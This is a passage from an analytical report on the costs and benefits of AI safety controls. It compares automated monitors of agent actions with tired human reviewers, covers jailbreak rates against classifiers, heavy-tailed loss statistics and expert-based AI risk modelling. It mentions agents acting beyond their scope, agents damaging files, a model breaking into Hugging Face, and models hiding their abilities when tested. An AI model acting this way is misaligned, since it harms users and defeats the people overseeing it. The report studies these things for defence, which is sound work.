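| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed once the scope was stated | Permitted actions blocked | Blocked once the scope was stated |
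|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Each checker judged only its own agent's actions, so the rows do not show which product is best. The samples are also small. In three runs on the same 24 actions with the same requests, the Claude Code checker missed 13, 10 and 16 actions.

Stating the scope helped much more than paying for a better model. When Yang and colleagues switched to stronger checkers, Codex and Qwen Code missed no fewer actions. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. When the agents repeated the jobs and were themselves given the scope statement at the start, none proposed an out-of-scope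 action in 384 runs. The researchers wrote these statements from the answer key, and ordinary users would leave things out. Even so, a firm should probably write down what its agent may touch before it pays for a better monitor, because writing it down costs almost nothing.

Monitors with a narrow job have quickly become less expensive to run. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions) from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version used 23% extra compute and refused 0.38% of real traffic, while the new version flags 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional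 Classifiers* puts the new version's extra compute at about 1%.

Most of the saving comes from using the large classifier less. In an intermediate version, a small classifier that cost a third as much checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the large one. Together they cost 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of what it would cost to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounted for more than three quarters of that remaining cost. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the internal activity the model already produces, and the total cost fell by a further factor of eight.

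Probes alone are not accurate enough for every kind of misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that they are less accurate than classifiers built on language models, and that cyber misuse is especially hard to detect because legitimate defensive work can look like an attack. But *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that a probe backed by a language model keeps most of the language model's accuracy and costs little more than the probe alone.

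OpenAI reports an overhead of roughly 20% for its own monitoring, far above the 1% for Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI's system follows agents through long tasks, while the classifiers only screen conversations, so a firm budgeting for an agent should expect an overhead closer to 20%.

### What reviewers catch when they are busy

People who approve many harmless actions in a row tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving each action separately is "already showing strain", and that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core weakness.

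In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones. Ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless actions, so a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness.

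Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, so the share of actions reviewed in the capacity formula is zero for those sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

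People did much better in a short experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
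|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model approves the safe ones, the person decides the rest | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |

The screening model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so every miss in either row was a person's decision. Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody. Some of the misses were fairly harmless. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a miss because nobody had requested the call.

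The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions instead of computer commands. A firm whose reviewers rarely see a real problem should expect results closer to Anthropic's.

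If reviewers do tire, sending them fewer cases can make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer sees every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when the reviewer sees only 64% of actions. These results depend on the fatigue curve Turan assumed, and nobody has yet fitted such a curve to real reviewers of AI agents. A firm therefore can't use them to set its own workload, but it should at least check whether its reviewers' catch rate drops over a shift.

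The best field data on overloaded reviewers come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

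| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The capacity formula fits the last row well. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If each reviewer's capacity for careful review is fixed, the share of pull requests with comments should fall to 39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1, or 19%, and it fell to 21%. Reviewers handled most of the extra work through approvals without comment, which roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. A firm that counted approvals as reviews would greatly overestimate the growth in its capacity.

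The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This could mean that the automated reviewers made up for the lost human attention, or that the comments had not been preventing many serious errors. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses many defects and incidents. The company's experience is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that human review was worthless.

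Other evidence suggests that the bottleneck is common. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume, though teams with the most to review may also be the most likely to adopt it.

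### Which comparisons the data support

Automated checks cost less per action than human review. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each approval. If one action in a hundred were unsafe and people still caught 60% of the unsafe ones, reviewers would spend 22 minutes for each one they stopped. At the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would spend 97 minutes.

Catch rates are harder to compare because the ranking can change with the choice of studies. In Yang and colleagues' repeat test, the Claude Code checker caught 33% on vague requests. Yan's participants caught more (59.6%), and Anthropic's testers caught less (13.6%). These groups all judged different actions, so neither comparison is very informative.

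Anthropic's experiment is the only one of these studies that tested both the monitor and human review on the same actions, and its results strongly favor the monitor for routine approval of single commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, but only a very large bias could explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points. The company also reports that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users chose their own mode.

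None of these results shows that a monitor beats an expert who reads carefully. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. People may also pay more attention to larger questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

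The hypothetical firm with three safety measures has an expected loss of $2 million. Human review costs it $400,000, so review has to prevent at least 20% of the loss to pay for itself. Reviewers like Yan's participants would easily prevent that much, but reviewers like Anthropic's testers would not. If the firm already had its monitor, which halves the expected loss to $1 million, reviewers would need to prevent 40% of the remaining loss. If they prevented 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the firm would spend $400,000 to avoid $50,000 of loss.

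The firm could instead keep its reviewers for the few actions that could do the most damage. If 1% of actions are unsafe and a reviewer catches 13.6% of those, a $1.80 review is worth paying for only if each unsafe action would cost the firm more than about $1,300. But if an unsafe action would destroy customer data at a cost of $1 million, the same inattentive reviewer is worth paying for as long as at least one in about 75,000 of the actions reviewed is unsafe.

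## What do heavy-tailed losses do to the ranking?

Most of the examples so far gave each kind of incident a single cost, such as $200 for an unsafe refund or $30 million for a large leak. Real incidents of the same kind vary in size, and a few can cost more than all the rest together. Economists call such losses heavy-tailed. *Information Risk Insights Study, Xtreme Edition*, by the research firm Cyentia Institute, attributes nearly 20% of the losses from 103 extreme cyber events to the NotPetya malware alone. When losses are heavy-tailed, the best choice of safety measure can depend on a number that a single firm can hardly measure.

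### The Pareto distribution and its tail index

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. It has a smallest loss, m, and a tail index, α, which determines how quickly larger losses become rare:

probability that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

Suppose the smallest loss, m, is $100,000. Lowering the tail index, α, from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the share of incidents that cost more than $1 million from about 3% to about 8%. The median loss rises only from $159,000 to $188,000, but the average, αm/(α − 1), rises from $300,000 to $1.1 million.

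To see why, we can divide the losses into bands that double in size: $100,000 to $200,000, $200,000 to $400,000, and so on. With an index of exactly 1, each band is half as likely as the one before but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average, about $69,000. There are infinitely many bands, so the average is infinite. With an index of 1.5, each band adds 29% less than the one before, and the sum quickly approaches a finite limit. With 1.1, each adds only 7% less, so very large and very rare losses make up much of the average. Below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

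*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with the St. Petersburg paradox. A lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

Chen and Wang accept that losses are limited because the world's money is finite. They still defend infinite-mean models because these often fit recorded losses better, and because adding a maximum loss can give varying or misleading answers. The average then depends mostly on a maximum that nobody has observed. For example, with an index of 0.7 and a smallest loss of $100,000, the average is $2.4 million if no loss can exceed $100 million, but $10.3 million if the limit is $10 billion.

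### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a firm has one incident a year, with a smallest loss of $100,000, and can afford one of two controls that cost the same. Control A halves the frequency of incidents, as a monitor with a 50% catch rate would. Control B caps each loss at $1 million, for instance by stopping an agent automatically once it has changed a certain number of records. A saves half of the average loss. B saves whatever part of each loss lies above the cap, which on average is

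m/(α − 1) × (m/cap)^(α − 1)

| Tail index | Average loss per year | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $63,000 |
| 1.3 | $433,000 | $217,000 | $167,000 |
| 1.2 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $315,000 |
| 1.1 | $1,100,000 | $550,000 | $794,000 |

B overtakes A in the ranking when the tail index falls below about 1.22. At an index of 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite without either measure, and it stays infinite when A halves it. B makes it finite, at about $432,000 a year for an index of 0.7. The 37% ceiling can't be used in this range, and neither can Callegaro and colleagues' model of clustered attacks, because both require a finite average loss.

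### How much data it takes to tell

A firm that estimates its expected loss by averaging past losses can rank the measures wrongly. Suppose the true index is 1.1 and the firm has records of 30 incidents. There is an even chance that the largest loss was less than $3.1 million. In that case the recorded average will be about $330,000, less than a third of the true average of $1.1 million. That is close to the $300,000 average for an index of 1.5, so the firm would rank A first even though B saves more.

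Estimating the index α directly works better. If the firm divides each loss by the smallest possible loss and takes the natural logarithm, the results average 1/α. After n incidents, the estimate of α has a standard error of roughly α/√n. If the true index is 1.1, the standard error after 30 incidents is about 0.2, so the estimate could easily be 0.8 or 1.4. Halving the error takes four times as many incidents.

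Telling a Pareto exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.1, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 113 incidents, or 113 years of data at one incident a year. In practice it takes far more, because real losses usually follow the Pareto formula only above some threshold. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rough guide, using only the largest 1% to 5% of losses. To have 113 losses in that range, a firm would need records of 2,260 to 11,300 incidents.

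No ordinary firm has such a record, and the industry as a whole barely has one. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) started with 132,126 cyber events collected by the data company Advisen. Only 3,792 of them, under 3%, included a dollar loss and basic facts about the company. The top 5% of those is 190 losses, and the top 1% is 38.

### What the records of cyber losses show

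The best-known estimates count stolen records instead of dollars. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal information and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 for events involving more than about 70,000 people. With an index that low, a dataset that covers twice as many years contains about 2.7 times as many stolen identities, even if incidents are no more frequent, so the average number per incident keeps rising as the dataset grows.

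*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) found an even heavier tail in 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. The tail index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Breaches of this size were under 10% of all events but accounted for over 99% of the stolen records. With a tail this heavy, the average is finite only if breach size has a maximum. The researchers detected one at about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half within five years. In 2016, Yahoo disclosed two breaches above even that projected maximum, one of at least 500 million accounts and another of more than a billion.

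The newest estimate comes from insurance claims. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find over 150 events from 2020 to 2024 that each hit several insured organizations. Measured by the number of victims, the events had a tail index of 0.74, so an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, which they equate with a loss of up to about $200 billion, should happen once every 206 years on average. They find this reassuring, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years. Two distributions with thinner tails also fit the data slightly better, though not significantly.

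An index for records or victims can't be applied directly to dollars, because Cyentia has found that losses do not rise in proportion to the number of records. If a breach ten times as large costs only four times as much, an index of 0.7 for records becomes about 1.16 for dollars, which is close to the point where A and B change places. However, Chen and Wang cite studies that put the index for cyber losses at 0.6 to 0.7.

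The dollar figures could come from a very heavy Pareto tail or from a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the average is always finite. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports a median loss of $603,000 for incidents from 2015 to 2024, a 95th percentile of $32 million, and an average of $14 million, 23 times the median. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile would have an average of about $11 million.

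Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 US insurance claims with recorded losses. Half exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000, and one in 40 exceeded $5 million. From $920,000 to $5 million, the loss grows 5.4-fold and the share of claims exceeding it falls fourfold, which implies a tail index of about 0.8. Policy limits hide part of the largest losses, so the true tail may be heavier. Verizon leaves out the average, which it says would be in the millions, because a few outliers distort it. Omitting it makes sense for describing a typical claim, but a firm choosing between A and B needs to know about the outliers.

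Pooled records also mix firms of very different sizes. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest thefts grew faster than the size of the organization, and a small firm can lose only the records it holds. Some of the heavy tail in the pooled data therefore comes from a few very large organizations, and a smaller firm may face a lighter tail. The evidence makes a tail index near or below 1 plausible for cyber losses but does not establish that any particular firm faces one.

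### What is missing for AI

Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI, because no large set of AI incidents with dollar losses exists. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) says that systematic insurance claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist, and uses losses from invented scenarios instead.

The incident databases contain ratings of harm. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each incident on ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. A rating of 4 need not mean twice the loss of a rating of 2, so a tail index calculated from such ratings would mean little. Most incidents also have low ratings. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of the self-driving vehicle incidents in its analysis were rated negligible or minor, which left too few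 serious ones to learn much from.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) examines the errors of 21 open-weight language models. For 17 of them, the frequency of errors fell with severity more slowly than an exponential distribution predicts, but a pure Pareto distribution was not the best fit for any. The severity scale has a maximum, so these results cannot show how the largest losses are distributed. They also describe only the models' errors, and the loss from an error depends on what someone does with the answer.

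The tail may get heavier. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst losses per incident appeared to rise. A notable case in 2022 involved an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which the company said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These are only a handful of cases, and Trout and colleagues say only that losses could become heavy-tailed. They also warn that AI changes too fast for past losses to be a reliable guide, so a developer that waited for 113 large incidents would be measuring systems it no longer used.

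Analysts can fill the gap with judgment. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting with loss data from a similar system without AI, then adding a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both the probability and the heaviness of the tail. This makes the assumptions visible, but the ranking still depends on them, since choosing 1.1 instead of 1.5 for the tail puts B above A.

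### Ranking by the worst years

A firm that worries more about ruin than about its average year can rank controls by conditional value at risk, the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. The table uses the worst 5% of years and assumes that, with A in place, half of all years have one incident and the rest have none.

| | Average year, index 1.5 | Worst 5% of years, index 1.5 | Average year, index 1.1 | Worst 5% of years, index 1.1 |
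|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $300,000 | $2.2 million | $1,100,000 | $16.8 million |
| A (half as many incidents) | $150,000 | $1.4 million | $550,000 | $8.9 million |
| B (losses capped at $1 million) | $237,000 | $0.9 million | $306,000 | $1.0 million |

B is better in the worst years at both indexes. So at an index of 1.5, the choice depends on whether the firm cares more about its average year or its worst years, and more data would not settle that.

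The 95th percentile, which banks call value at risk, is easier to estimate but can mislead. It favors A at both indexes ($464,000 against $737,000 at 1.5, and $811,000 against $1 million at 1.1) because it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are.

Conditional value at risk averages the losses in the worst years, so it needs data that firms rarely have. In a 30-year record, the worst 5% is one or two years. For Pareto losses, the measure is three times the 95th percentile at a tail index of 1.5, eleven times at 1.1, and infinite at 1 or below. Even the 95th percentile is hard to track over time. Cyentia found its estimates unreliable and used the 90th for most of its trends. B is an exception because, if its cap holds, the average of the worst years cannot exceed $1 million, whatever the index.

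### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The analysis so far treats the last dollar a firm loses as no more important than the first. That assumption is hard to defend for a catastrophe that affects a whole society. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) drops it and examines how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in an uncertain future.

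An extra dollar is worth more to people who have little. In the usual formula, its value is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes a dollar worth four times as much. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, each adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of the dollar, and the total is infinite. Expected Pareto losses are infinite for the same reason when the index is below 1.

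Weitzman's fat tail comes from uncertainty about how much consumption growth varies. Suppose growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Anyone who estimates the width from limited data has to allow for the chance that the curve is much wider than it looks. The resulting forecast has a fatter tail than any bell curve, fat enough to make the expected value of the extra dollar infinite for any positive η. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Willingness to pay then has no limit except one that the analyst imposes, such as a minimum level of consumption.

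William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under limited conditions. The tail must be very fat, and the value of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these conditions imply that society would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of total ruin, which is not how people treat other remote dangers. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the infinity disappears once the value of an extra dollar has an upper bound. A thin-tailed risk can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

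These replies refute the claim that society should pay an unlimited amount. They answer less well Weitzman's underlying worry that the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the bound, just as the average Pareto loss depended on the assumed maximum. An infinite willingness to pay would not help rank measures either, because it would justify any price for every measure that reduced the risk at all.

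### Making incidents rarer or making them smaller

A firm that cannot measure its tail index can still compare how much each wrong choice would cost. Buying B would cost it $87,000 a year more than buying A if the index is 1.5, while buying A would cost it $244,000 a year more than buying B if the index is 1.1. If these are the only two possibilities and the controls have the same price, B is the better choice unless the firm is at least 74% sure that the index is 1.5.

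Measures that limit the size of a loss from an AI agent include narrow permissions, spending limits, backups and automatic stops. The hypothetical firm with three safety measures faced a 5% chance each year of a $30 million leak. If a limit on how many records the agent can read kept any leak to $3 million, the firm would save $1.35 million a year, more than any of its three measures saves alone. The limit would stop the agent from doing some useful work, and the firm should count that lost work as part of the cost.

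A cap also makes the remaining options easier to rank. With an index of 1.1 and a working cap of $1 million, the firm can use 30 incidents to estimate the average loss of $306,000 with a standard error of about $49,000. It can then compare them by expected loss.

However, the cap has to hold in the worst cases. Suppose B works for every incident except those that would cost more than $10 million, about one in 160 at an index of 1.1. B's saving then drops from $794,000 to $107,000 a year, and A is the better choice again. Ordinary testing would probably miss this failure, because the cap works more than 99% of the time. Srivastava accepts a lower loss per incident only if the firm can defend its estimate of what the limit achieves. For a capable agent, that defense should include testing whether it can get around the limit.

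A firm also needs a cap on its total loss from incidents that happen together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so one faulty update could affect many users at once. If such an update made the firm's agent fail in 200 customers' accounts on the same day, a cap of $1 million per account would still allow a loss of $200 million.

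Developers cannot cap some harms this way. Once a model has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon, restricting its later actions does not undo the damage. The developer can limit the harm only by preventing the disclosure, and others may have to contain the consequences.

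## Can a catastrophe of unknown probability be included?

If a developer cannot limit the size of a harm, it has to make the harm less likely, and the value of doing so depends on how likely the harm was to begin with. For the worst outcomes, there is no past record from which to estimate that probability. A developer can try to estimate it from smaller pieces that experts can judge, or look for a way to decide that does not need a trusted probability.

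### The case for estimating

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* for putting numbers on AI risk even while the numbers are poor. One reason is that results can show a numerical forecast to be wrong, while almost no result could disprove a forecast that damage will rise "significantly". If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from some attack by ten, and yearly losses stay the same, somebody has to find the bad estimate.

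Numbers also let regulators set limits they can enforce. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A capability threshold can't replace such a limit because it doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable.

### From a test score to yearly damage

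The method has six steps. In a companion study, Murray and colleagues applied it to criminals and states that use AI in cyberattacks. They treat the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack as a product:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They began by choosing scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives hundreds, so they favored attacks that were common in the past and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking power plants. Nine scenarios remained, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.

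Next, the modelers break each scenario into parts. They split the chance of success into stages, such as getting into a network, running malicious code there and moving to other machines. The attacker has to get through every stage, so the modelers multiply the probabilities. Experts find a narrow stage easier to judge than a whole attack, but a detailed chain of stages assumes one route, and real attackers may take another.

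The third step is to estimate a baseline, the damage expected if attackers had no useful AI. The estimate draws on incident records and case studies, and a specialist reviews each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

To include AI, they use scores on two benchmarks to represent an AI system's abilities. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select about five from each benchmark.

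The fifth step links those tasks to the attack. The researchers ask experts to imagine an AI system that can solve a given task but nothing harder, and then to estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that system would be to develop working malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, following a version of the Delphi method.

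Collecting estimates from experts is a lot of work. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer in the roles of five invented specialists.

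Finally, a computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly damage. An example with invented figures shows how the parts combine.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
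| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $90 million |

No row's value doubles, but together the changes raise the damage 4.5-fold. An evaluation of the success rate alone would show a 60% increase and miss most of the change.

### What the estimates showed

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. An AI that could solve all the tasks in both tests would raise it much further. None of the four factors in the product was the main cause in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

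In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the damage. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, which is possible. But part of the drop comes from the way the method turns ranges into averages. For quantities such as damage it uses

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

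Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.5 million to $10.5 million. The average is $2.5 million. If the language model then estimates the damage with AI at $1.5 million, with a range from $1 million to $2 million, the average is $1.5 million. Although the best guess rises by 50%, the average falls by 40%, only because the second range is narrower. Murray and colleagues report that the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

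Both the people and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the resulting increases in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten between the people and the model.

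One of the human experts gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Some hardly adjusted their ranges, although an expert who disagrees with everyone else ought to report a wide range. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Estimates for catastrophes need further caution. The experts estimate uncertainty about the average, which probably understates the total uncertainty when losses are heavy-tailed, and the researchers recommend modeling the extremes separately. The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, for which records exist. They expect it to work for biological weapons and loss of control too, but loss of control has no baseline without AI. Every scenario also assumes the test scores are accurate. If a model hides its abilities because it recognizes a test, all the estimates will be too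 low.

### Does the method show what a safeguard is worth?

A catastrophe of unknown probability can't be included yet, because the nine scenarios leave out most of the safety measures a developer would buy. They assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around a model's restrictions or by modifying a model whose weights anyone can download. They also leave out any improvement in the victims' defenses. So the results estimate the size of the problem before anyone responds.

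The researchers suggest adding one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the invented example, AI adds $70 million to the yearly damage. If a safeguard cut the probability of access from 100% to 60%, it would save $28 million. But if half of the attackers it blocked could get the same help from another model, it would save only $14 million. A developer can measure how well its own safeguard resists attack, but it learns little from this about where the attackers go next.

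The breakdown into stages is more useful to the companies under attack, but it too is easy to misread as showing where a dollar of defense achieves the most. It shows where the threat is growing, because the study estimates which stages AI makes easier (most of all running code, getting in and doing the final damage). The attacker's chances of success at each stage multiply, so halving any one of them halves the expected damage, whether that chance was 90% or 10%. A defender therefore needs to know what halving each one would cost.

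### False precision

Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources, both of which a firm does when it ranks safety measures.

Small errors in the estimates compound when an attack has many stages. If the experts give each of ten stages an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has an estimated 11% chance. At 70% each, it has a 3% chance. Few people can reliably tell a 70% chance from an 80% one, yet that difference changes the estimate for the whole attack almost fourfold.

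Combining experts' estimates causes a similar problem. Suppose three experts put the yearly probability of a $10 billion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The average probability gives an expected loss of $37 million a year, while the median gives $10 million. The most pessimistic expert accounts for nine tenths of the average, so a firm that used the average would in effect set its budget through its choice of experts. The real panel had a milder version of this problem. In the ransomware scenario, the average damage was higher than at least three quarters of the values in the human experts' own distribution.

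Some harms also can't be treated this way at all. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination and human rights violations, which are hard to express in a single unit, and loss of control, which has no history to learn from.

These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but weaker reasons to describe the probability in words instead. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts descriptions such as "moderate" or "critical", and two readers can take "moderate" to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred without finding out that they disagree. A range of numbers at least makes the disagreement visible, and a firm can then check whether its ranking of safety measures changes anywhere within that range.

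### Asking experts about the measures directly

Another way to handle the missing data is to ask experts which measures look promising, without asking how likely the catastrophe is. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) did this for RAND, a US research organization, in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In January and February 2025, they questioned 24 American experts on AI technology and policy in three rounds about 11 categories of legal and policy measures.

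The panel found most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the end it was more skeptical about the feasibility of most of them than at the start. It considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the two most promising categories. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. The experts thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years.

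This ranking needed no probabilities, but it mixes how much a measure would help with whether anyone would adopt it. Mandatory audits might prevent more harm than voluntary standards and still rank lower because the experts did not expect a government to impose them or did not want it to. The ranking is reasonable advice for someone deciding which policy to campaign for. But a developer choosing between a monitor and a team of reviewers can adopt either one immediately and needs to know only how much harm each would prevent.

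The answers also date from early 2025, well before an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and an event like that can quickly change views on what is feasible. As with the experts who rated the Defense Department's precautions, the panelists could all agree and still be wrong.

### Break-even analysis

A firm often does not need to know a probability exactly. It may be enough to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which the decision changes. Break-even analysis calculates that point:

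break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ (size of the loss × share of the risk that the measure removes)

Suppose a firm loses $4 million a year to routine errors by its AI system and also faces some chance of a $10 billion catastrophe. It can afford one of three measures, each costing $1 million a year. A monitor would prevent 60% of the routine losses but have no effect on the catastrophe risk. A filter for dangerous requests would halve the probability of the catastrophe but have no effect on the routine losses. An automatic shutdown system would prevent 40% of the routine losses and reduce the probability of the catastrophe by 20%. The table shows the residual loss in millions of dollars a year, excluding the cost of the measure.

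| Yearly chance of catastrophe | No measure | Monitor | Filter | Shutdown system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.01 | 1.61 | 4.01 | 2.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 104.0 | 101.6 | 54.0 | 82.4 |

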